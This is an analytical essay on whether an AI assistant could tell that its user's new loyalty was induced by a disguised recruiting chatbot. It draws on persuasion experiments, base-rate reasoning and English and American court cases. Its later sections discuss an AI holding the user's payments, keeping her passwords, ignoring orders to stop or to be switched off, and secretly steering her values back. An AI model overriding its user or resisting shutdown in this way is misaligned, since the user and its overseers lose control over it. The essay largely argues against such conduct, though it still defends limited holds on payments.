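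Speed is an unreliable sign of manipulation, even though people usually change their values gradually and Mele's Beth changed overnight. It would flag a hunter who watches a deer he wounded take an hour to die and gives up hunting that afternoon, although he has learned something about hunting that he had avoided thinking about for twenty years. It would also miss Ana, whose values changed over three months. If the AI treated three months as suspiciously fast, it would have to question many people who had just fallen in love or started a new job. A movement could also avoid being detected this way by telling its chatbot to take longer.

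Isolation can help to produce new values or result from them, so the AI should look at when it began. Suppose a woman enters an enclosed convent after two years of visiting it and arguing about it with her brother, who thinks religion is nonsense. She has cut herself off because of what she believes, after hearing the other side. Ana's order to cut off her family also looks like isolation. If the chatbot was discouraging her from talking to her sister in the second week, before she had any loyalty to the movement, the isolation helped to produce the loyalty. If she stopped calling her sister after she had joined, it may only be a result.

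The test of full disclosure is a practical version of Christman's. Susser and colleagues say that people who learn they have been manipulated feel "played", so a value is suspect if its holder abandons it on learning how she acquired it. But people can also abandon a value out of embarrassment. Suppose a man starts volunteering at a hospice because a colleague invited him, and comes to care about it deeply. A year later he learns that she invited him only because she was attracted to him, and he feels foolish and stops going. Everything she told him about the hospice was true, and he had seen the work for himself, so her motive did not make his concern for the patients any less sincere. Ana passes this test, but as with Christman's, so would anyone who had been manipulated thoroughly enough.

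Waiting until several signs appear together would clear the hunter and the vegetarian, but the AI could still wrongly suspect other sincere people, because the signs tend to occur together in sincere cases too. Someone who has a sudden religious experience may well join a close community, see less of her old friends, and not explain herself to them for months. Three such signs are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

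### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

The signs above come from older ideas about cults and con men. Recent experiments suggest that a persuasive chatbot may work quite differently. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them of a position, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

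The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than one point, a small effect given how much people worry about it. Each extra factual claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

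An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

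One of the training methods resembles the indifference that Klenk describes. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, without checking whether it helped anyone see their reasons. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a movement with little money could do something similar. In the freely available models, the method also increased the number of factual claims, so choosing replies without regard to reasons produced conversations that looked more like reasoned argument.

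*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

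In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching.

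### How long the effects last

In the 2025 research, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted its participants again in September, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

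If Ana's loyalty works like these opinions, a break from the chatbot would weaken it, but two weeks would probably be too short for her to learn much. Even if her loyalty faded, that would not show that the movement had manipulated her, because the effects of ordinary arguments also fade, and those of the human persuaders faded at least as much.

A larger reason for caution is that most of this research measures opinions and choices. A person can come to support a new housing policy, or give away 20p, without caring about anything new. The participants were also paid to take part, and they talked to a stranger for minutes rather than over three months of evenings. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Repetition might produce a lasting change, or it might only renew an effect that would otherwise fade. These experiments don't show that a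 chatbot can give someone a new loyalty like Ana's.

### Could Ana or her AI detect it?

The 2026 experiments came close to testing whether people can detect dishonest persuasion. After each conversation, participants said whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So if Ana tells her AI that the chatbot has always been honest with her, her impression is weak evidence that it has been.

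Her AI could do better at checking facts. In the 2025 research, the automated fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a fact-checker detects falsehood, not manipulation. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a chatbot restricted to true statements could be nearly as persuasive as before.

Suppose the movement's chatbot won Ana over with hundreds of true statements about poverty, loneliness and the movement's good work, but left out whatever counted against joining. Jones and Bergen cite selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. The three accounts of manipulation could each lead to a different verdict. Susser and colleagues would find less hidden from Ana once she knew who ran the chatbot. For Noggle, it would matter whether the movement's leaders thought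 the missing facts were relevant to her, and for Klenk, how the movement chose what to send. The transcript would not establish what the leaders thought or how the movement made that choice.

An AI that scanned the chatbot's messages for flattery, threats and emotional pressure would not flag this conversation. If it looked for dense, one-sided argument, it would flag the chatbot, but also lawyers' briefs, campaign leaflets and probably much of what the movement's critics have written. Blocking argument would also harm Ana more than blocking flattery, because some of the chatbot's points may be good and she would lose the chance to consider them.

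The experiments suggest one measure that doesn't require judging the movement. If Ana agreed, her AI could pass on the chatbot's messages in short instalments, about as fast as a person would send them. A similar limit cut the persuading AI's effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments, though that AI was still as persuasive as a well-coached debater. The delay would give Ana time to think of objections. It would also slow down a good language tutor, so she might want to apply it only to strangers who are trying to change her mind.

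The same limit should apply to Ana's own AI. An assistant that answers the movement with 37 facts in 15 minutes has the same advantage over her that the chatbot had. If it talks her out of her loyalty that way, she will have changed her mind twice, with little evidence that the better argument caused either change.

### How often a warning would be right

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the cases it flags when what it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system monitors 10,000 people who have each just had a significant change in values, and that 1% of the changes are induced. The system catches 90% of the induced changes and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

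Suppose a detector examines 10,000 value changes, of which 100 are induced. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary changes, so about 15% of its 585 flags are right. If 20% of the changes were induced and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 82% of its flags would be right.

| | 1% induced | 20% induced |
|---|---|---|
| Induced changes | 100 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 90 | 1,800 |
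| Missed | 10 | 200 |
| Ordinary changes wrongly flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 15% | about 82% |

If a share b of changes is induced, the share of flags that are right is 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)).

At the 1% rate, an AI that held up people's money after every flag would be wrong more than five times out of six. It would obstruct 495 people who had found a new faith, a new cause or a new partner in the ordinary way, to catch 90 who had been through something like Ana's experience. For half of its flags to be right while it still caught 90% of the manipulated people, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of ordinary changes. But a flag that is right 15% of the time can still justify a question, because asking all 585 flagged people whether they know who is behind their new companion would take each of them a minute.

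A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the AI examined the 585 flagged cases again with a different method that had the same error rates. It would again flag 81 of the induced changes and about 25 of the ordinary ones, so about 77% of the people flagged twice would have induced values. That figure is too hopeful because the warning signs overlap. A check for isolation would flag the woman in the convent, and a check for a break with her former life might flag her for the same reason.

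The share of changes that are induced also depends on which group the AI compares Ana with. It may be very low among everyone who has recently changed their values, but it must be much higher among people who spent three months talking to a disguised recruiter. The AI may reasonably use the second group because it knows that Ana belongs to it. The AI's starting estimate can also let in the judgement about values that a neutral detector was supposed to avoid. If the AI starts with a 20% suspicion of small religious movements and a 1% suspicion of well-known charities, the same conversation, flagged by the same detector, will look 82% likely to be manipulation in the first case and 15% likely in the second. That difference is fair if the AI has evidence about how each group recruits. If it only reflects what the AI or its developer thinks of the groups' causes, the AI is judging the new values.

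A similar judgement can enter earlier, when cases are labelled for the detector. To show that it catches 90% of induced changes, its developers need cases that someone has already labelled as induced or not. People who follow Noggle would label a conversion by a sincere but frightening preacher differently from people who follow Klenk. If the labellers tend to call a conversion induced when they dislike where it led, a detector trained on their labels will reproduce that bias, even if the name of the cause is removed from its data. The developers could check for this by giving the labellers pairs of transcripts in which the same methods are used for different causes, such as one where someone recruits Ana into the movement and one where someone talks her out of it.

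## How protection becomes imposition, and what could limit an AI

Courts and parents dealt with people like Ana long before AI assistants existed. English judges have developed a power to protect adults who are mentally competent but under someone else's influence. In the United States in the 1970s, some parents who thought a religious movement had taken control of their adult children hired people to seize them and argue them out of their beliefs. Both the judges and the parents claimed to be restoring people's freedom, but they sometimes took it away.

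### An English power to "liberate" autonomy

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows a court in England and Wales to decide for an adult who cannot decide for herself, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The Act might cover Ana in the case where an attacker controls her stimulator, but it would not in the case where she talked to a chatbot. In cases the Act does not cover, judges have used the inherent jurisdiction, a power of the High Court to act where no statute provides a remedy.

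Munby (2005), in *A Local Authority v MA & Ors*, a case usually called Re SA, used the power to protect a deaf woman who was about to turn 18. SA could communicate properly only in British Sign Language, which neither of her parents knew. Social workers feared her family would take her to Pakistan and marry her to a stranger. A psychologist found that she understood what marriage is and so had the legal capacity to marry, but he doubted she would understand what a particular marriage involved. For example, he and an interpreter could not get her to understand that immigration rules might keep a husband out of the country.

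Munby decided that the power covers a vulnerable adult who is under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to choose freely. His examples of other reasons include deception, misinformation, tiredness and depression. He added that when a parent or dominating relative appeals to affection, duty or religion, very little pressure may be enough. A court can also step in while it is still investigating, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the adult is in one of these situations. He suspected there were few if any theoretical limits on the orders a judge could make.

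His order was much narrower than that. It mainly bound the parents, who could not arrange a marriage until SA had consented in writing, after an explanation in sign language. The bridegroom also had to agree in writing to live with her in her home town. These were largely SA's own conditions. She had said she wanted her parents to propose a Muslim husband for her approval, and that he must speak English and live in her city. Munby said he was acting to "protect, support and enhance SA's capacity to control her own life and destiny", and on these facts that is a fair description. But the order had no end date. He expected it to last until she married, and if she had decided before then that she was happy to live in Pakistan, she would have had to ask a judge to change it.

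The Court of Appeal confirmed the power in 2012, in a case about a man who lived with his elderly parents. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others*, the local authority alleged that he was violent towards them, controlled who visited them, and tried to make his father sign over the house. He disputed most of this. The Law Gazette's *High Court* reported that both parents had legal capacity when the case began, but that a social work expert who interviewed them thought their son's influence might have deprived them of the ability to decide about contact with him.

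The son argued that Parliament had covered the whole subject in the Mental Capacity Act, and that any further power would undermine people's autonomy. The judges answered that autonomy was a reason to keep the power, since the power was partly aimed at "enhancing or liberating the autonomy" of people under coercion. They recommended a "facilitative, rather than dictatorial" approach. 39 Essex Chambers illustrate this with diners who cannot read the menu in a Japanese restaurant. A judge should find them an interpreter rather than choose their dinner. For Ana, the interpreter might be someone who explains who runs the chatbot and helps her spend a few weeks away from it. She would then decide what to do with her money.

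But the court refused to limit the power to temporary orders that give someone space to think. One of the judges, Lord Justice Davis, tried to limit it in another way. He said that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that a court needs much more than an unwise decision to intervene.

### When the protected person disagrees

In some cases the person wants the court's help. Amina Al-Jeffery's father was allegedly holding her in a locked flat in Saudi Arabia. She wanted to come home to Britain, so in 2016 a judge ordered him to let her return and made no order telling her what to do. Pritchard-Jones, in *‘Palm Tree Justice’*, distinguishes this from the more common and more difficult case, in which a court suspects that somebody else's influence produced the wish itself. (Palm tree justice is justice that a judge improvises without settled rules.)

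A young woman with learning disabilities, known as FD, was in the more difficult position. She was legally competent to choose her company, and she wanted to keep seeing her father and an older man who dealt drugs. In Landmark Chambers' *Decision making, mental capacity and undue influence*, the barrister David Lock accepts that both men were probably bad for her. But he objects that the court decided she was vulnerable and that it should keep them away, without requiring proof that either had legally wronged her. FD denied that she was vulnerable, and although the order named only the two men, it took away company she wanted.

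Whom an order names therefore matters less than it seems. Restraining a father who has locked his daughter up gives her what she wants, while restraining FD's friend overrules FD almost as directly as forbidding her to leave the house. A filter on the chatbot overrules Ana in the same way once she knows who runs the chatbot and wants to keep talking to it.

Local authorities and health bodies have also asked for orders against the person they wanted to protect. Pritchard-Jones describes a health trust that used an urgent order to have a man taken to hospital without warning him that it had applied for one. The Court of Appeal later criticised the trust for this. In another case, a judge stopped a woman from living at home with her parents, and a different judge later discharged the orders. When a council feared that someone was grooming a young woman, it asked a court to stop her from travelling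 to Brazil, but the court refused.

### Mr Meyers and his son

Hayden (2019), in *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers*, went furthest in treating a competent man's decision as somebody else's. Douglas Meyers was nearly 98, blind and diabetic. He lived in his bungalow with a son, KF, and had promised his dying wife that he would look after him. KF frightened off so many carers that no agency would send any more. In September 2018 Mr Meyers rang an emergency line 15 times in one day. Social workers found him without a mattress, heating or proper food, dehydrated and hallucinating because of an infection.

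He recovered in a care home. In October he said that he did not want KF to live with him. From November he asked to go home to KF, and by then he had full legal capacity. The council supported him and wanted the court to declare that the council had done everything the law required. Its social worker was certain that KF was no longer coercing him, if he ever had. Hayden found no evidence that KF had forced his father to do anything against his will.

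Hayden overruled Mr Meyers anyway. He thought KF's influence worked through his father's love, guilt and sense of duty, and was "malign in its effect if not in its intention". In his view, the relationship had become so intense that Mr Meyers could not make a properly informed decision about living with his son. Mr Meyers said he would rather die as a result of KF than live without him, which Hayden could not easily reconcile with his obvious appetite for life and his ambition to reach 100.

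That is weak evidence that the choice was not his own. Many people who want to live still accept a serious risk for someone they love, as parents do when they donate a kidney to a child. Most people would give love and duty as their reasons for looking after a difficult son. If acting on those reasons counts as being under the son's influence, Mr Meyers could hardly have given any reason for going home that the court would have accepted as his own.

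The judgment stopped Mr Meyers living with his son, KF, but no longer required him to stay in the care home. He could go back to his bungalow, with carers, once KF had left. Hayden described this as limiting "his choices, not his liberty". After the hearing, lawyers for both Mr Meyers and the council told Hayden that the judgment might well deprive Mr Meyers of his liberty, because the care home could be the only place left for him while KF stayed in the bungalow. Mr Meyers's barrister suggested an order against KF instead. Pritchard-Jones doubts that Mr Meyers would have felt much difference, since either order would keep them apart.

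Mr Meyers was back home by March 2019, and Mental Health Law Online's *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* links to a newspaper story whose headline quotes him telling the judge that he was "living again". That is a good result, and he might not have survived another autumn like the last one. It makes the intervention easier to defend as a way of saving his life, but we learn little from it about whether his wish to live with KF had been his own. To his credit, and as Berlin would have wanted, Hayden acknowledged that he was encroaching on Mr Meyers's autonomy and gave the preservation of Mr Meyers's life as the reason.

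### The case for and against the power

Pritchard-Jones thinks judges have never said when influence stops a decision being someone's own. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a court must identify a particular decision, show that the person can't understand, retain, weigh or communicate what it requires, and trace this inability to the person's mind or brain. It may not infer incapacity just because the decision is unwise. The inherent jurisdiction has no equivalent safeguards, so in theory a judge could use it against a coerced decision to buy a goldfish as readily as a coerced refusal of a blood transfusion. She argues that without a threshold, the courts practise a "second-order paternalism" in which they tell people that their decisions are not the ones they really want to make.

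The judges have sometimes held back. One refused to use the power on a man who had accepted a community sentence to avoid prison, because a stark choice can still be a free one. In 2022 Hayden himself declined to force medical treatment on a competent patient who was not under anyone's influence. 39 Essex Chambers' *Judgment of Lieven J emphasises proper limits of the inherent jurisdiction* (2019) reports on a local authority that tried to separate a husband and wife but withdrew its application during the final hearing. The judge wrote a full judgment anyway and held that physical disability and complicated family relationships are not enough to justify using the power.

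There is still a good case for the inherent jurisdiction. The people who most need protection from a violent son may be too frightened of him to ask for it. Only the victim can apply for some court orders against harassment, and the police may never hear about what is happening. Parliament left undue influence out of the 2005 Act after a committee heard that a provision on it would be extremely complicated to draft, so without the inherent jurisdiction the elderly couple might have had no protection. Nobody has a very good answer to Munby's question of why SA should be less safe the day after her eighteenth birthday than the day before.

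Lock would have courts intervene only when someone has committed a provable legal wrong. He points to Allcard v Skinner, a nineteenth-century case in which a woman had given money to her religious order. The court presumed undue influence because her position in the order left her unable to decide freely what to do with her property, and the presumption stood because she had received no independent advice. She still lost because she had waited too long to sue. The law allowed her to seek the gift's return but left that decision to her.

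Pritchard-Jones considers a different replacement, in which courts would ask whether somebody is controlling or coercing the victim instead of whether she is "incapacitated". English criminal law already defines controlling or coercive behaviour within families by whether the conduct is repeated and has a serious effect.

Both proposals shift the focus from the victim's mind to the other party's conduct, which would also help Ana's AI. Showing that the movement lied about who ran her companion is much easier than showing that her loyalty isn't really hers. But such a rule would not cover a movement that did nothing unlawful, or help someone wronged only by a son who loves him.

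### Deprogramming

American "deprogrammers" seized members of new religious movements, kept them in a house or motel room, and argued with them until they gave up the faith. Many were adults, and their parents usually paid the deprogrammers.

The law professor Richard Delgado made the best-known legal case for intervention in *Religious Totalism* (1977). Valid consent requires both knowledge and capacity, and Delgado argued that some movements prevent a recruit from ever having both at once. When he first meets the group, he can think clearly, but it hides its identity and what it will ask of him. By the time he learns these things, isolation and pressure have weakened his ability to judge them.

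The argument fits Ana well. In the second week she could think for herself but did not know that a movement ran the chatbot. By the fourth month she knows, but Delgado would say that she can no longer weigh what she knows. Her AI can check what she knows, and the remedy for her ignorance is to tell her in the second week. It is much harder to establish that she has lost the capacity to weigh the facts. If the AI's only evidence is that she has heard them and still wants to belong, then the only way a convert could prove that she can still think for herself is to leave.

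The California Court of Appeal faced this problem in Katz v. Superior Court (1977). The parents of five adult members of the Unification Church had persuaded a judge to give them temporary legal control over their children so that they could have them deprogrammed. They relied on a statute that protected people who were likely to fall prey to schemers. The appeal judges found this standard too vague to justify taking away an adult's liberty for that purpose. They also saw that a court could not decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed these people without judging the faith. The orders violated the children's religious freedom unless the parents could show that their children were too disabled to look after themselves.

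In Peterson v. Sorlien (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled more favourably to the parents. A student belonged to a group called The Way, and her father took her, then an adult, to a house where others tried to deprogramme her. She resisted for about three days, then began to cooperate. She stayed for nearly two more weeks, during which she went out and had chances to leave. She later returned to her fiancé, who was also a member, and sued. A jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment, and the court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that her parents sincerely and reasonably believed the group had impaired her judgement, and that at some point she had gone along with their actions.

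Her later cooperation does little to justify the first three days. She gave it after people had confined and pressured her, which is how her parents thought The Way had obtained her loyalty. If pressure makes a recruit's consent to the movement worthless, it should also reduce the value of her consent to the people removing her from it. An AI that had secretly turned Ana against the movement could likewise cite her thanks as evidence that it had been right.

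### The same mistakes in an AI

These cases suggest some warning signs that an AI has moved from protecting Ana to imposing on her. One is treating what she believes as proof of how she came to believe it. Suppose the AI reports that Ana wants to give away everything she owns, and that nobody would want this without being manipulated. Many Christian monks and nuns give up all their property, and Ana's mother might say the same about them. The AI should be able to describe the manipulation without mentioning Ana's wish to give away her property.

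Protection also becomes imposition when nothing Ana says can count in her favour. The AI could treat calm argument as evidence that the chatbot has coached her, and anger as evidence that the chatbot has made her unstable. FD's denial that she was vulnerable did not help her, and a convert's defence of her faith did not persuade a deprogrammer. Before the AI talks to Ana about the transfer, it should record which answers would make it stop objecting. If it can't think of any, the conversation can't affect whether it objects.

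Protection with no end is also suspicious, even when each extension seems reasonable. SA's order was gentle and she could apply to end it, but nobody had to justify it again after six months. An AI can renew a hold every morning without effort and, unlike a court, has no backlog of other cases to discourage it.

The most serious sign is that the protector judges its own case. The parents in Peterson decided that their daughter's judgement was impaired, brought in the deprogrammers, and then relied on the result. Mr Meyers at least had an unpaid barrister, a psychiatrist's report and a published judgment that other lawyers have criticised ever since. Ana's AI might collect the evidence, judge it, enforce its own decision, and write the only record of what happened. If it is wrong, it may be wrong about thousands of people on the same day, because other users have copies of the same system.

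An AI also raises problems that a judge or a parent does not. Its ideas about what counts as manipulation come from its developer, who is a third party to Ana, like the movement. She can leave an assistant she dislikes, but she had no say in its training, and an update could change its standards overnight. If it filters out everyone who tries hard to change her mind, then in ten years its filtering will have shaped her opinions, and she will have had little practice in resisting persuasion by herself.

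An AI that ignores orders it blames on manipulation also becomes impossible to correct when it is mistaken about the manipulation. If it may ignore Ana's order to send the money because the movement produced that order, it can use the same excuse to ignore "stop reading my messages" or "I am switching you off." A clever movement would tell her to give these orders, but she would also give them if the AI had got everything wrong. The AI could use the same excuse against its developer's engineers, who, for all it can tell, might also have been manipulated.

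So Ana should be able to dismiss her AI whether or not it thinks her values are authentic. The drawback is that the movement will start by advising every new recruit to get rid of the assistant, and the AI will then have to hand over the passwords and leave. If Ana wants more protection, she can arrange it somewhere the AI does not control, for example by asking her bank for a withdrawal limit that takes a month to lift.

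### What developers have told their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should treat users. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit their psychological weaknesses. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. It may decline to help with something it objects to, but it should be open about declining. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic also gives very high priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it.

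The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's broader goals, the model should say so briefly, then respect her decision once she has made her position clear.

These rules mainly concern the AI's own influence on a user, so applying them to Ana takes some interpretation. Both sets of rules would forbid the well-timed photographs and letters, and both would let the AI tell Ana that the transfer conflicts with what she used to want. After she has confirmed the order, OpenAI's rule suggests the AI should carry it out, while Anthropic's leaves the AI more room to say openly that it won't. But declining to make the transfer is much milder than keeping the only passwords to her account after she has asked for them, which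 would be hard to describe as merely declining.

### An adviser that listens only to Ana

Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, suggests another way to stop an AI imposing someone else's standards. He imagines a personalised adviser that helps a user work out who she wants to become and, once paired with her, takes in information only from her. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz had objected that a company or government could use such an adviser to manipulate its users. Lang replies that third parties would have no obvious way to influence an adviser designed like this.

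Lang concedes that it would be difficult to verify that a company had built the adviser this way and not hidden its own values in it. He also concedes that the adviser would need some commitments that don't come from the user, including basic logic, standards of evidence, and a theory of how people's values change. He thinks developers may need to disclose some of these commitments.

The theory of how values change matters most for Ana, because it determines whether the AI regards her loyalty as growth or as damage. The developer would supply that theory. Disclosing it would help, because Ana could then at least choose between an assistant that gives weight to a person's past values and one that gives weight to their present values.

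Closing off the adviser's other sources would not keep the movement out either, because Lang accepts that the user goes on exchanging ideas with the rest of the world. Ana would tell the adviser about her new friend and, later, her new convictions, and it would treat both as information about Ana. With no other sources, it could never find out who runs the chatbot. The design protects her from an adviser corrupted by outsiders, but makes the adviser less able to protect her from outsiders who influence her directly.

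Queloz also worries that a user can't argue with an AI on equal terms. In a dispute about what she really values, it can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang agrees that this would be hard to resist but thinks it should be, just as it would be if thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing. Lang's view seems right when the question is whether today's mood is out of character. It is less convincing for Ana, who doesn't deny that she felt differently last year but says she has changed. Examples of what she used to think can't show that she was wrong to change.

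### Limits on Ana's AI, and what they cost

None of these sources gives a test that Ana's AI could use to know for certain whether to hold the transfer. The AI can still follow rules that limit the harm if it has misjudged her.

The AI should warn Ana before it does anything else. In the second week it can show her who owns the chatbot, and if it later holds a payment, it can tell her so and explain why. Warning her loses any element of surprise, because she may repeat the warning to the chatbot, which can then prepare an answer. She may also become more attached to the chatbot, as people sometimes do to a friend when someone criticises him. If manipulation is rare, most warnings may be false, and she may learn to ignore them. In the stimulator version, the current is altering her wishes, so the AI can't wait for a discussion. It should lock the attacker out and tell her immediately afterwards.

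The AI should also act on the source of the influence before it restricts Ana. It can report the disguised chatbot to the company that hosts it, and offer to filter or slow down the chatbot's messages. A court can order a violent son to stay away, but an AI can only ask the company to act, and the company may do nothing. If the AI is mistaken, an honest group could lose its service because of the report. Once Ana knows the facts, the AI should filter the messages only with her agreement, since like FD she may want the companionship.

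When the AI does restrict Ana, it should delay only what she could not undo. It can let her monthly £20 go through, and probably the letter to her family too, perhaps after suggesting that she sleep on it. It can hold back her savings, because the movement might spend them before she could reclaim them, even if a court would later presume undue influence, as it did in Allcard v Skinner. A patient movement could get round this rule by asking for £20, then £200, then £500 a month, until she had little left. The AI could treat the payments as one large gift once they pass a total, but Ana ought to set that total, and if she never did, the AI would have to use its own judgement. Delay can also have effects she cannot undo. If the movement is buying a house for its members on Friday, she may lose a room in it because of a two-week hold.

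Every hold needs an end date that the AI announces at the start. Two weeks would allow Ana to see an independent adviser, and the AI should extend the hold only if it learns something new, such as that the movement has lied to her about where the money goes. Her still wanting to give does not count as new information. Singapore's police have to let a victim pay after at most 180 days, and Ana's AI, which has far less authority than the police, should have to stop much sooner. This rule has two drawbacks: the AI will sometimes send the money while still believing that someone manipulated her, and a movement that knows the rule can tell its recruits to wait.

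Someone other than the AI should decide whether a longer hold is justified. Ana's sister knows her well, but she can hardly be neutral when Ana has just ordered the AI to cut off her family, and the deprogramming cases show how far loving relatives may go. The developer has its reputation to protect. A person Ana chose before she met the movement would be better, and for a very large sum a court would be better still, because she could have a lawyer and appeal. But even an outside decision-maker might not respect her wishes. Everyone around Mr Meyers had eventually agreed to let him go home, but the judge stopped him.

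Review also takes time and money, and it intrudes on Ana's privacy. The reviewer would have to read some of what she told the chatbot on lonely evenings, and if she refuses permission, the AI should let the hold expire rather than send the conversations without it. If the AI selects the messages for the file, it partly decides the case, so Ana should see everything it submits and be able to add her own account.

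Finally, the AI should never secretly try to change Ana's values back. It may argue with her openly, offer to arrange a meeting with a former member, and pass on her mother's letters when they arrive. Under this rule, some people may spend their lives in a movement that deceived them because open argument never persuades them, even though a year of carefully chosen photographs would have brought them home. The rule is also hard to check, because an assistant that sorts messages and writes summaries is always choosing what to put first. The AI could keep a record of what it left out or moved down, and let Ana read it whenever she likes. She probably wouldn't look often, but the AI would have to behave as if she might.
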